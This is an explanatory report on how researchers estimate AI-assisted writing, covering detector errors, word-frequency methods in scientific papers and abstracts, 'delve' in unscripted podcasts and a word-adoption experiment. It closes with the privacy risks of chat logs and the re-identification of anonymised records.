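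Turnitin, which sells a detector, replied that it had found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Detectors can misjudge longer texts too. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on 135,389 manuscripts by non-native speakers, before and after professional editors had corrected them. Among manuscripts from before ChatGPT, one detector flagged none as AI-written and another flagged all. Editing cut one detector's false-alarm rate from 16.7 to 7.6 percent and raised another's from 25.2 to 31.6 percent, though the authors and content were the same. The researchers used each detector's default settings, and better tuning might have avoided some of the worst results.

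Commercial detectors do better on text written entirely by AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero and Pangram rarely labelled essays from before ChatGPT as "AI". But when the researchers also counted the label "mixed" and accepted less confident verdicts, GPTZero's false alarms rose about tenfold. Many writers use AI only to edit or translate, so detectors are least reliable on the kind of help that studies of AI use most need to count.

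An error rate is easier to deal with in a total than in a single case. Suppose a detector flags 90 percent of AI essays and 2 percent of human ones, and it flags 1,080 out of 10,000 essays. A researcher who knows both rates can work out the share of AI essays:

(10.8 − 2) ÷ (90 − 2) = 10 percent

So there are about 1,000 AI essays. The detector caught 900 of them and wrongly flagged 180 others. A researcher estimating the total doesn't need to know which 180 were wrongly flagged, though a teacher would. The two main methods for estimating AI use from word counts make the same correction, using words instead of a detector.

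### Blending human and AI vocabulary

Liang and his colleagues developed a mixture method. They count how often each word appears in texts from before ChatGPT. Then they have a language model reduce similar texts to outlines and expand the outlines into full texts, and they count the words in those. Finally, they look for the mix of the two sets of word frequencies that best matches the texts they want to study.

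Suppose "intricate" appears in 1 of every 1,000 human sentences and 11 of every 1,000 AI sentences. If it appears in 3 of every 1,000 sentences in this year's press releases, then 20 percent of those sentences must be AI-written, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 11 = 3. The real method uses many words at once and estimates the AI share as the value that makes the observed text most probable.

Liang tested the method on mixtures of AI text and pre-ChatGPT human text with known AI shares. The estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the true share for peer reviews of scientific papers and within 3.3 for press releases. Several detectors failed the same test because their estimates were almost the same whatever the true share was.

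In a test on scientific abstracts, the estimate rose by about 1 percentage point when AI only proofread them, was around 50 percent when AI restructured them, and reached up to 97 percent when AI wrote them entirely. The method therefore measures something like the share of sentences that AI has heavily rewritten, and it misses most people who only use a chatbot to correct their grammar.

### Complaints, press releases and job advertisements

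*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method outside science, to texts from January 2022 to September 2024. The texts included 687,241 complaints that Americans had sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a government agency, and more than half a million company press releases. The table shows the estimated share of AI text.

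| | Second half of 2023 | August–September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer complaints | 15.3% | 17.7% |
| Press releases on Newswire | 24.3% | 23.8% |
| Press releases on PRNewswire | 16.4% | 16.5% |
| United Nations press releases | 10.1% | 13.7% |

Before ChatGPT's release, the method wrongly attributed about 1.5 percent of complaint text and 2 to 3 percent of press release text to AI, so false positives explain only a small part of the shares measured since then.

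The share was much lower in job advertisements on LinkedIn, at 3 to 4 percent across all firms in 2023. Among small firms, it was 14.1 percent for those founded after 2015 and 4.0 percent for those founded before 1980. These figures may be a better guide to AI use than employers' survey answers, because they don't depend on how a manager understands a question. However, they cover only one task, and a firm that uses AI to write advertisements may use it for nothing else.

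Complaints from areas where fewer people have degrees showed slightly more AI use (19.9 against 17.4 percent). Most other evidence on AI adoption points the other way. In browsing records, for example, richer households took up ChatGPT faster. But the complaints record where people live, not their education, and people who complain about a bank may be unusual for their area. State estimates ranged from 2.6 percent in West Virginia to 29.2 percent in Arkansas, and a template letter that many people copied could produce gaps that large.

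The estimated shares stayed level in late 2023 and 2024, perhaps because most of the people who wanted AI help already had it, or because newer models' writing had become harder to tell from human writing. Liang and colleagues found some support for the second explanation when they rebuilt their AI vocabulary with a model from August 2024 and got slightly higher estimates for press releases. Their data end soon after that month, too early to show whether the shares have risen since.

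### Counting excess words

A weakness of the mixture method is that researchers have to guess which models and prompts writers used, and different prompts produce different words. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2025) needed no AI text. It borrowed the idea of excess mortality, in which statisticians compare the deaths in an epidemic with the number that earlier years would predict. Applying this method to words in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts showed that AI had processed at least 13.5 percent of those from 2024. The change in vocabulary was larger than the one during the COVID pandemic.

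Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing*, improved the method. For each marker word, they measured its frequency, meaning the share of papers that contain the word at least once. They drew a straight line through the figures for 2018 to 2022 and extended it, which gave the frequency they would expect if only humans were writing. The share of papers with AI help then has a lower limit:

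AI share ≥ (observed frequency − expected human frequency) ÷ (1 − expected human frequency)

Their example is the word "these". In December 2025 it appeared in 50 percent of abstracts, against an expected 33 percent. The gap of 0.17 is already a lower limit, because at least 17 of every 100 abstracts contain the word only because of AI. Dividing by 1 − 0.33 raises the limit:

0.17 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 0.25

The division corrects for abstracts that would have contained "these" anyway. If AI had helped with 25 of every 100 abstracts and put "these" in all of them, about 8 of the 25 would have had the word without any help, so only 17 would count as excess. In reality AI doesn't use "these" every time, so it must have helped with more than 25. If it used the word in 70 percent of the abstracts it helped with, the share would be 0.17 ÷ (0.70 − 0.33), or 46 percent.

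Researchers can't observe that 70 percent, but they can choose a measure for which the true figure is close to 100. An AI-edited abstract may not contain "these", but it will probably contain at least one word from a long list of markers. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore counted the papers that contained any word from a set drawn from 379 markers.

A larger set of markers isn't always better. The 200 rarest markers together gave a limit of only 11 percent for abstracts in December 2025, less than "these" gave alone, because AI often uses none of them. If the set includes too many common words, nearly every human paper contains at least one, so the formula divides by a number close to zero and the result becomes unstable. Holzwarth and colleagues tried 19 versions of the set, from only rare markers to nearly all the markers, and kept the one with the highest limit among those with an acceptable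 margin of error. They argue that this limit is close enough to the true share to serve as an estimate.

That step makes the result more useful but also easier to get wrong, because an estimate can be too high or too low, while a lower limit is still correct if it falls well below the true share. Choosing the highest of several noisy figures also tends to favour one that is too high by chance. When Holzwarth and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated texts, it recovered the true share to within 2 percentage points. But the simulation supplied accurate word frequencies for human writing, which researchers studying real papers have to forecast.

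### Biomedical papers up to December 2025

Holzwarth and colleagues applied the method to 1,194,287 biomedical papers in PubMed Central, a free archive that the US National Institutes of Health runs. The table shows the estimated share with signs of AI help. The last three rows are based on random 255-word passages, because a longer text gives AI more chances to use a marker word.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
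|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole papers | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |
| Abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Passage from the Discussion | 10% | 35% | 57% | 68% |
| Passage from the Methods | 3% | 14% | 28% | 32% |
| Passage from anywhere in the paper | 7% | 21% | 36% | 40% |

Authors seem to use AI about twice as often in the Discussion as in the Methods. AI use in these papers showed no sign of levelling off, unlike in the press releases.

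The 89 percent includes every paper in which AI helped with any part, so a paper with one paragraph polished by a chatbot counts the same as a paper that a chatbot wrote entirely. The last row gives a better idea of how much of the writing involved AI. About 40 percent of passages showed signs of AI, but the share of words that came from AI could be lower, since AI may have changed only a sentence or two in each passage. Some AI passages of that length will also contain no markers, which would make 40 percent an underestimate of the share of passages with AI text.

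The estimates for 2025 were highest in South Korea (85 percent), China (82 percent) and Taiwan (80 percent), and lowest in the United Kingdom (28 percent). Countries where most people speak English as a first language averaged 37 percent, while all others averaged 72 percent. Much of this gap is probably real, because AI is more useful to someone writing in a foreign language. But Kobak's team suggested in the 2024 preprint of their paper that native speakers may use AI just as often and be better at noticing and removing its unnatural words.

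The method is also less precise for native speakers. In the United States, 93 percent of papers already contained one of the chosen words in 2022, and 97 percent did in 2025. The American estimate of 39 percent therefore depends on the few papers that contained none of them. If the expected human frequency for 2025 had been 96 percent, the formula would have given 25 percent, and if it had been 93 percent, the formula would have given 57 percent.

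Treating authors from all countries as one group probably makes the total slightly too high. The formula assumes that the papers AI touched would otherwise have used marker words as often as the rest, but AI use was highest in countries whose authors had used those words least, so AI had more room to add them. With the word set they used for countries, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated 68 percent for all papers in 2025. Averaging their estimates for English-speaking and other countries, weighted by number of papers, gives about 61 percent. The comparison is rough because some papers list no country and the mix of countries has changed over time.

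### Estimates of 18 and 35 percent for the same abstracts

Earlier estimates were much lower, and they differed. Holzwarth and colleagues cite two studies of abstracts from computer-science preprints in early 2024. Liang's group estimated that AI had modified 18 percent, and Geng and Trotta (2024), in *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?*, estimated 35 percent. Both studies compared human vocabulary with AI vocabulary, but they produced the AI vocabulary differently.

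Geng and Trotta took 10,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT and asked GPT-3.5, the model behind its first version, to "revise the following sentences". In computer science, this reduced the average number of uses of "is" from 2.01 to 1.73 per abstract. If the average in new abstracts had fallen to 1.91, the share revised with AI would be 0.10 ÷ 0.28, or 36 percent. If authors had used a gentler prompt that removed only half as many uses of "is", the same fall would mean that AI had revised 71 percent. Geng and Trotta present their estimate of 35 percent as conditional on their prompt.

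Liang's group had the model write whole passages from an outline, which changes the wording much more than asking it to revise does. The more each AI text differs from human writing, the fewer AI texts it takes to explain a given change in vocabulary. In Liang's later test, abstracts that AI had restructured registered as about 50 percent AI. If AI had restructured 35 percent of the abstracts, his method would therefore report about 0.35 × 0.5, or 18 percent. The match may be a coincidence, but the two studies could be describing the same behaviour.

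Similar choices explain much of the range among estimates for 2024. Sanger and Maurer (2026) produced one of these estimates in *Have Large Language Models "Enhanced" the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* by applying Kobak's method to abstracts from the American Society of Civil Engineers.

| | Texts | AI share in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Kobak and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | at least 13.5% |
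| Sanger and Maurer | Civil engineering abstracts | 15.3% |
| Liang's group | Computer science abstracts (February) | 18% |
| Geng and Trotta | Computer science abstracts (January) | 35% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | 31% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Whole biomedical papers | 52% |

The first and fifth rows both describe biomedical abstracts from the same year. Kobak and colleagues reported the gap between observed and expected word frequency without dividing it, and meant it as a minimum. The two collections of abstracts aren't identical, but most of the difference between 13.5 and 31 percent comes from the method, so plotting the two figures together would wrongly suggest a surge in AI use.

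### What scientists say about writing with AI

Holzwarth and colleagues also compared their estimates with surveys of scientists, and in this case the self-reports agreed well with the word counts. In three surveys from 2023, between 20 and 22 percent of respondents said they had used AI to write or refine their work, and the word-count estimate for that year was 19 percent of papers. In two surveys from late 2023 and the first half of 2024, the share ranged from 28 percent who had used AI to edit a paper to 50 percent who had used it to fix grammar or rephrase text. In mid-2025, more than 70 percent of respondents to a survey by the publisher Wiley said they used AI for writing assistance, and the word-count estimate for the whole year was 77 percent of papers.

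People tend to answer narrow questions accurately, such as whether they have used AI to help write a paper. Scientists also seem to disclose AI use more readily in surveys than in their papers. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a leading conference on human–computer interaction, finds that explicit acknowledgements of AI help remain rare, far rarer than changes in vocabulary would suggest.

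The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the surveys measure the share of people who use AI, while the word counts measure the share of papers written with its help. If each of a paper's four authors had an independent 30 percent chance of using AI on it, 76 percent of such papers would have some AI help. The figures match best if one author does most of the writing. Wiley also asked only a few hundred people, some of them outside universities, and people interested in AI may be more willing to answer a survey about it.

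Still, the two sources have different weaknesses. Researchers who lie in surveys do not change how often the word "these" appears, and a sudden change in human vocabulary would not make people claim to use AI. It is hard to think of a single error that would raise both figures at the same pace for three years.

### Would human vocabulary have kept to its trend?

The excess-word method depends on a forecast of how people would have written without AI. Holzwarth and colleagues consider such a forecast reasonable for a few years after ChatGPT's release but less so as time passes. The method counts some human writing as AI writing if people imitate chatbots, and it misses some AI writing if people avoid marker words.

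Sanger and Maurer found that many marker words had been growing more common in civil engineering abstracts in the decade before ChatGPT. To account for steady growth, they fitted a straight-line trend to each word's frequency and measured how far the word departed from it in each year since 2005. The 32 largest departures all came in 2024 and 2025. "Underscore" was about 2,600 percent above its expected frequency in 2025, whereas "sustainable", an ordinary fashion in the field, was 96 percent above its own in its most unusual year.

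A rough check on the biomedical figures suggests that the forecast of word use without AI matters little to the conclusion that AI use is widespread, but a good deal to the exact percentage. At least one of the 251 words that Holzwarth and colleagues used to compare countries appeared in 83 percent of papers in 2022 and 95 percent in 2025. Their estimate of 68 percent implies that they expected about 84 percent without AI. To account for the whole change, human authors would have had to raise the figure by 12 points in three years, when the earlier trend predicted about one. But if the forecast were 87 or 81 percent instead of 84, the estimate would be 62 or 74 percent.

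Changes in subject or format can also look like changes in style. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026) compared more than 37,000 papers on language technology from before and after ChatGPT's release. "Embedding" became less common and "prompt" more common because research topics had changed, but plain words such as "use" and "good" also gave way to "utilize" and "comprehensive". Miletić and Falk then had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from before ChatGPT and found similar changes in style, which makes it more likely that AI caused the shift in style in the published papers.

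In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.5 million full papers in five fields and found that biomedical papers had become more alike, especially after 2022. Much of the similarity, which at first looked like AI making everyone write about the same topics, came from standard statements about licences and authors' contributions, which journals increasingly require. When the researchers removed 105 such phrases, most of the apparent trend disappeared.

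They did find that AI had affected some words. Of 14,484 they tested, 796 rose sharply after 2022 and 199 declined, with the largest shifts in computer science and almost none in mathematics. But the length, structure and technical vocabulary of papers mostly continued along their earlier paths. This is compatible with the 89 percent figure, because if most authors use AI to polish a draft, nearly every paper could show signs of it while science as a whole looks much the same.

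### A check in Korean

Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, applied the method to 398,296 Korean abstracts from 2018 to August 2026. Korean attaches endings to its words, so he counted dictionary forms to avoid treating one verb as dozens of separate words.

Lee tested the trend assumption by running the analysis on years before ChatGPT, as Ibrahim and Zaki did for Reddit. In these placebo tests, sets of marker words produced a false excess of at most 2.9 percentage points. He also chose the marker words using one half of the journals and measured them in the other, so that words that had risen by chance in the first half couldn't inflate the result.

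In 2026, 60.1 percent of Korean abstracts contained at least one of 47 markers, compared with an expected 27.0 percent. This 33-point gap is more than ten times the largest placebo result. One verb meaning "suggest" or "imply" appeared in 21.4 percent of abstracts, four times its expected frequency. The Korean abstracts showed nothing unusual in 2023 and began to change only in late 2024, about a year after the English abstracts of the same articles.

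The Korean estimate also depends heavily on the calculation. Holzwarth's formula divides the 33-point gap by 1 − 0.27, which gives 45 percent. The full procedure, which also searches for the most revealing set of words, gives 72.1 percent. Lee prefers to report 33 percent as a minimum. When he kept only the markers that three language models all classed as matters of style instead of subject, 14.7 of the 33 points remained. But when he compared each 2026 abstract with the most similar earlier one from the same journal, the gap was 34.1 points, so a change of topics probably doesn't explain the gap.

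To see what kind of AI help could have produced the change, Lee had five models write or edit Korean abstracts. At least one of the 47 markers appeared in 61 to 70 percent of the normal-length abstracts that models drafted from a title. Polishing existing abstracts raised the share from 24 percent to between 26 and 35 percent. If every author who used AI had it draft the abstract, the observed gap would mean that 77 to 97 percent of abstracts had AI help. Polishing alone could not produce the gap even if every author did it. Like the mixture method, these calculations depend on the choice of models and prompts, and Lee treats them as scenarios.

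He found similar words rising in 47,165 Vietnamese abstracts but gave no estimate of AI use, because the mix of journals had changed too much. The placebo test on these abstracts produced a false excess of 9.1 points, larger than the biggest rise for any word in 2025, which was 3.7 points.

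## Changes in how people speak

Word counts in written text can't show whether an author pasted a marker word such as "delve" from a chatbot or picked it up from reading chatbot prose. Unscripted speech avoids this problem because people can't paste text into it. If people say "delve" more often in unscripted speech, their own vocabulary has changed.

Changes in prepared speech may come from chatbots writing the text rather than from people speaking differently. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 30,000 abstracts from machine-learning conferences with 1,000 talks. Eight words that ChatGPT favours, such as "significant" and "crucial", became more common in both, though less so in the talks. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the speakers may have written their slides or notes with a chatbot. Similarly, more British parliamentary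 speeches now begin with "I rise to speak", which some observers attribute to ChatGPT's use in speechwriting, according to the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*.

### Finding conversations without a script

The largest study of speech is *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024). It began with academic talks on YouTube and later added podcasts, and a July 2026 revision relies mainly on unscripted podcasts.

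The researchers sampled 1,407,131 English-language episodes published between January 2017 and April 2026 and screened them twice. They first ran software that tells voices apart on ten minutes from the middle of each episode, and kept the 931,450 episodes with at least two speakers and four exchanges. Two hosts can still read a script to each other, so the researchers then checked for "um"s, repetitions and corrections, which people produce when they make up sentences as they go. Three people who did not know the study's purpose rated 399 episodes from clearly scripted to clearly spontaneous, and the researchers trained a program on these ratings. The program was right about 90 percent of the time, and 824,634 episodes passed.

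The researchers transcribed every episode with the same speech-recognition model because published transcripts can be inconsistent over time. In YouTube's transcripts, "um" suddenly became more common around May 2020, probably because YouTube had switched to software that writes such sounds down. The researchers also had a language model check the meaning of each marker word in context, since a raw count of "swift" includes mentions of Taylor Swift, a programming language and a banking network.

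### A counterfactual made of other words

To find out which words ChatGPT prefers, Yakura and colleagues asked versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to polish scientific abstracts written before ChatGPT's release, then compared how many abstracts contained each word before and after polishing. "Delve" ranked first, and in one set of abstracts, polishing by GPT-3.5 multiplied the odds that an abstract contained "delve" by about 380.

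The next step was to estimate how often podcasters would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never come out. A comparison like the one between developers and electricians would need another word that had moved just as "delve" had, and no single word did. The researchers therefore blended several, a method that economists call synthetic control. For each word that ChatGPT prefers, they did the following:

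1. They listed words that ChatGPT uses about as often as people do.
2. They removed the 20 words closest in meaning. If people say "delve" instead of "explore", then "explore" falls because of ChatGPT, and including it would exaggerate the effect.
3. From the rest, they took the 100 words whose frequency had moved most like that of "delve" in the six years before ChatGPT.
4. They gave these words weights that add up to 100 percent, chosen so that the weighted average followed "delve" as closely as possible over those six years.
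5. They kept the weights fixed and calculated the same average for the months after the release. This is the counterfactual.

*ChatGPT Is Changing the Words We Use in Conversation*, a Scientific American article on an earlier version of the study, described the control words as synonyms, but the 2026 version excludes synonyms from the controls. The table illustrates the idea with two control words and invented figures for the share of episodes that contain each word.

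| | Late 2016 | Late 2022 | Early 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control word A | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Control word B | 1.0% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Half A, half B | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| "Delve" | 2.0% | 2.4% | 3.6% |

The blend matches "delve" until ChatGPT is released and then predicts 2.5 percent. The observed figure is 3.6 percent, or 44 percent higher. In the real study, the blend for "delve" in science and technology podcasts was 24 percent "arc", 20 percent "dose", 16 percent "convey", 12 percent "trauma" and 11 percent "Mars", with smaller amounts of six other words. These words have little to do with delving, but their combined use only needs to match how the use of "delve" changed before ChatGPT.

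A blend could drift away from its word by chance, so the researchers repeated the procedure with each of the 100 control words in place of "delve". For each word, they calculated the ratio of the mismatch after ChatGPT's release to the mismatch before it. "Delve" had the largest ratio of the 101 words, which would happen about 1 percent of the time if ChatGPT had no effect.

### The rise and fall of "delve"

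The table shows how far "delve" was above or below its counterfactual in two periods, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Podcasts | 13–18 months after release | November 2025 – April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | −15% (−35 to +8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to +75) | −11% (−40 to +31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | −30% (−50 to +3) |
| All categories | +9% (−15 to +32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |
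| Sports | −7% (−40 to +41) | −38% (−68 to +13) |

The rise is clear in science and technology, borderline in business and education, and absent in sports. Across all podcasts combined, it could be zero, so the finding applies to some kinds of English-language podcasts, not to how English speakers talk in general.

By the last six months, the estimate for "delve" in science and technology was 15 percent below the counterfactual. The interval includes zero, so the word may have returned to where it would have been anyway. Even so, the fall from 44 percent above the counterfactual is large, at about 41 percent relative to the control words.

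Oddly, "delve" ended up furthest below its counterfactual in sports and in the sample of all podcasts, where it had hardly risen. People who had always used the word may have dropped it once it became known as a chatbot's word. The counterfactual may also be wrong, because it relies on a blend fitted to the years before 2022 to predict more than three years ahead, and any change in how much podcasters talk about Mars or trauma will shift that prediction.

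Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers avoid words that mark them as AI users. This fits an experiment described by the Reuters Institute, in which paid raters generally preferred texts with chatbot vocabulary but not those containing "delve" or "nuanced". The models have also changed, and GPT-5 makes "delve" slightly less likely to appear when it polishes an abstract, so recent users see the word less often. The podcast data can't show how much of the fall each cause explains.

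Most other words moved less. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, 28 grew faster relative to their controls after its release, 13 clearly so. The average speed-up was about 7 percent a year, and reshuffling the words at random rarely produced more than 3 percent. Leaving out "delve" hardly changed the average. "Meticulous", "boast" and "showcase" stayed up, while "underscore" fell back. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) describes a similar split in writing, where well-known markers of AI use may decline after public scrutiny while less noticed ones keep rising.

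The words that ChatGPT underuses, compared with people, did not become rarer in speech. Podcasters seem to have added some of ChatGPT's vocabulary without giving up their own.

### Seventeen podcasts before and after

*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), a smaller study, found weaker and more mixed results. It used 22.1 million words from 1,326 episodes of 17 conversational podcasts about science and technology. Each podcast contributed as many episodes from before 2022, mostly 2019 to 2021, as from 2023 to 2025.

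Of the 20 marker words that occurred, 14 became more common. The increase was statistically significant for five: "surpass", "boast", "strategically", "align" and "significant". On a weighted average, use of the 20 words rose by about 23 percent, while use of 87 of their synonyms rose by about 3 percent, an increase that could be due to chance. Use of "delve" rose by 47 percent, but with about 30 uses before 2022 and 50 after, the increase was not statistically significant.

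The two studies disagree about some words. "Crucial" fell by 25 percent in the smaller study but is among the dozen words with the clearest growth in the larger one. Anderson and colleagues compared raw frequencies with no counterfactual, so a word that was already declining would show a fall even if ChatGPT had slowed the decline. Their later period also runs into 2025, so its average would combine any early rise with a later decline.

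The larger study draws a fresh random sample of episodes every quarter, so most of its speakers in 2024 are different people from those in 2021. An influx of academics or marketers into podcasting could therefore have raised the use of "delve" without anybody changing how they talk. Comparing the same 17 shows reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the guests change and because Lex Fridman's show grew from about a fifth of all the words to nearly a third as its episodes got longer.

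### Other explanations for the podcasts

Changes in subject can look like changes in style, as they do in scientific papers. Yakura and colleagues found that "pandemic" and "vaccine" became rarer in podcasts after 2022 while "python" and "gpu" (a kind of computer chip) became more common, but these changes don't reflect the words chatbots tend to use. They therefore study only words that ChatGPT adds when it polishes a text. This works for "delve" and "meticulous", which aren't tied to any subject, but less well for "align" in the smaller study, because podcasters now often discuss how to align AI with human values.

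The words might also have spread without ChatGPT. Many were already becoming more common in writing before 2022, and expressions such as "touch base" have spread quickly without AI. Tom Juzek, who worked on the smaller study, told the Reuters Institute that "causality is really hard to show" and thinks chatbots are more likely to be speeding up changes already under way. A synthetic control allows for a steady rise but not for a sudden fashion. Yakura and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis as if ChatGPT had been released in each of 28 earlier months, and none gave as large an average speed-up as the real date. This test cannot rule out a fashion that began independently in the same months as ChatGPT's release.

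It is harder to rule out that some speakers were reading from AI-written notes. The screen for spontaneous speech checks only the middle of an episode, so an episode with an AI-written introduction can still pass. "Delve" is so rare that a few scripted uses could explain the rise. In the smaller study, people said it about once every 20 episodes before 2022 and once every 13 afterwards. One scripted "delve" in every 35 or so episodes, in an advertisement or an opening question, would account for the whole increase. In the larger study, the rise remained after the ten science and technology shows that used "delve" most were removed, so a few hosts with AI-written scripts can't explain it, but many hosts reading short AI-written passages could.

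The method also relies on most people using the same chatbot. Yakura and colleagues scored words using OpenAI's models from 2023 and early 2024, and their main estimates end in May 2024, when a new model replaced GPT-3.5 for ChatGPT's free users. Since then people have spread across several chatbots with different vocabularies. The Reuters Institute described a comparison of texts about diabetes in which ChatGPT wrote "glucose" where Google's Gemini more often wrote "blood sugar". The sociologist James Evans told Scientific American that word patterns will become harder to tell apart as models mature, so researchers may have to study sentence structure instead.

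### Testing whether people pick up a chatbot's words

The July 2026 revision adds an experiment that randomly assigned which words people encountered. The researchers recruited 500 people online and analysed results from 496. In a typed chat, a chatbot helped each participant work out which of six pictures it was looking at, and the participant then described that picture aloud. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to use only one word from each of nine pairs, such as "mug" or "cup" and "repair" or "fix".

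After 12 rounds of the game with the chatbot and three minutes of distracting puzzles, people described new pictures aloud without it. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the other word 23 percent. During the game the figures had been 61 and 17 percent, so most of the effect remained after the break. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

The 35-point gap overstates the chatbot's effect on word choice because it compares people who encountered "mug" with people who encountered "cup". Someone who had encountered neither would probably use a given word about 40 percent of the time, midway between the two groups' rates, so the effect of encountering it is closer to 18 points. When people later chose between the two written words, they picked the chatbot's word 63 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

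The podcast data don't record whether any speaker has used ChatGPT. The experiment shows that chatting with a chatbot can change what people say afterwards, and random assignment rules out AI-written notes, changes of subject and existing fashions as explanations. But participants already knew both words in each pair and were tested only a few minutes after the chat, whereas people who say "delve" on podcasts may have taken up a less familiar word and kept it for months.

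Evidence on whether people copy the way machines speak is mixed. *Will AI shape the way we speak?* (2025) reviews studies in which people matched their words, pitch and speaking rate to a machine's, much as they do with other people. *Mind the Style* (2026) found no clear evidence that users adopted the positive words that one version of a chatbot used more often than another. People may copy a partner's words because they need to name the same objects, which users in that study did not have to do.

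Podcasters can also learn the words from each other. One of the podcast study's researchers told Worldcrunch that the change also reaches people through friends in academia or business who use ChatGPT. This would still be an effect of ChatGPT, but it means the rise of "delve" doesn't measure how many speakers use a chatbot or how strongly a chatbot influences each user. Anderson and colleagues think a stronger causal claim would require tracking speakers over time, along with their AI use and how much AI-written language they encounter. In practice, researchers would need recordings of people's conversations as well as their chat logs.

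## What each kind of trace costs in privacy

Few people would agree to give researchers both their chat logs and recordings of their conversations, and the recordings would include their friends too.

Survey respondents decide what to tell the researcher and can skip questions. People who leave traces choose their words for a chatbot, a search engine or a friend, and most never learn that a researcher used the record. Anthropic, for example, doesn't ask each user before studying Claude conversations, because its privacy policy lets it analyse them in aggregate. How much privacy people lose depends on what the record contains and who can see it.

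### What each record reveals

Published text carries the least privacy risk. Nobody can tell from Holzwarth and colleagues' percentages whether a given scientist used AI. The risk rises when somebody runs a detector on one person's essay, because a false alarm can hurt that person. It also rises when somebody gathers everything one person has posted. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) showed in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that language models can link pseudonymous accounts on the forum Hacker News to real people, which would take a human investigator hours.

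Payroll records such as ADP's contain nothing that workers wrote, but they show exact pay, which many people keep secret. A few ordinary facts can be enough to find someone's record. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney calculated in 2000 that about 87 percent of Americans have a unique combination of postcode, sex and date of birth.

A browsing history covers much more of a person's life. The address of a Google results page contains the search terms, so a list of addresses can reveal an illness or a debt. Comscore's households agree to install its software, but the software also records any guest who borrows the computer.

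Chats can reveal even more. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A language model flagged personal information in 34.5 percent of 1.24 million messages. About a quarter of these concerned work or education, roughly 16,600 were about physical health, and 8,000 contained account credentials. People with more to hide were probably less willing to volunteer, so the share of messages with personal information may be higher among other users.

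Another 17,000 or so messages were about family life and relationships. A woman who asks ChatGPT how to help her depressed brother describes his health as well as her own worries. If she agrees to donate her chat history, she shares his information without anyone asking him.

Zaman and Garimella compared the chats of 212 of the Indian volunteers with other records from the same people. They had a language model guess each person's characteristics from one record at a time and scored the guesses from 0 to 1, where 1 means every guess was right.

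| | ChatGPT | Google searches | YouTube searches | YouTube videos watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Education | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Vote | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Income | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.72 |

Chats revealed more about age, education and politics, and searches revealed more about income and religion. Some of these scores are easy to achieve, since a model that guessed "Hindu" for every Indian would probably do well on religion.

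The researchers could score the guesses only because the volunteers had already stated their religion, income and vote in a questionnaire. Surveys also collect sensitive facts, and more exactly than a model can infer them. This questionnaire asked about caste too, but the researchers refused to have a model guess it because they feared this would make automated caste profiling seem legitimate.

### Records without names

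Companies usually remove names before they share records, but people have still been identified from such records several times. In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 customers, with a number in place of each name. Within days, reporters from the *New York Times* identified one customer, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from searches that mentioned her town and her surname. She had also looked up her friends' medical conditions, so a stranger reading the list could have wrongly concluded that she had them herself.

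A few months later Netflix released 100 million film ratings by about 480,000 subscribers, also without names. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that knowing eight of a subscriber's ratings, with dates accurate to within two weeks, was enough to single out 99 percent of the records, even if two of the ratings were wrong. They then matched some records to people who had rated films publicly on IMDb. A full list of someone's ratings can hint at their politics or sexuality, even though a single rating isn't very private.

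Re-identification works by combining facts that many people share. Suppose a chat log shows that its author is a vet, lives in a certain county, has twins and changed jobs this year. In a country of 10 million adults, if 1 in 1,000 is a vet, 1 in 50 lives in the county, 1 in 20 has twins and 1 in 10 changed jobs, the search narrows like this:

10,000,000 → 10,000 → 200 → 10 → 1

None of these facts is a name, so software that deletes names would leave them all in place.

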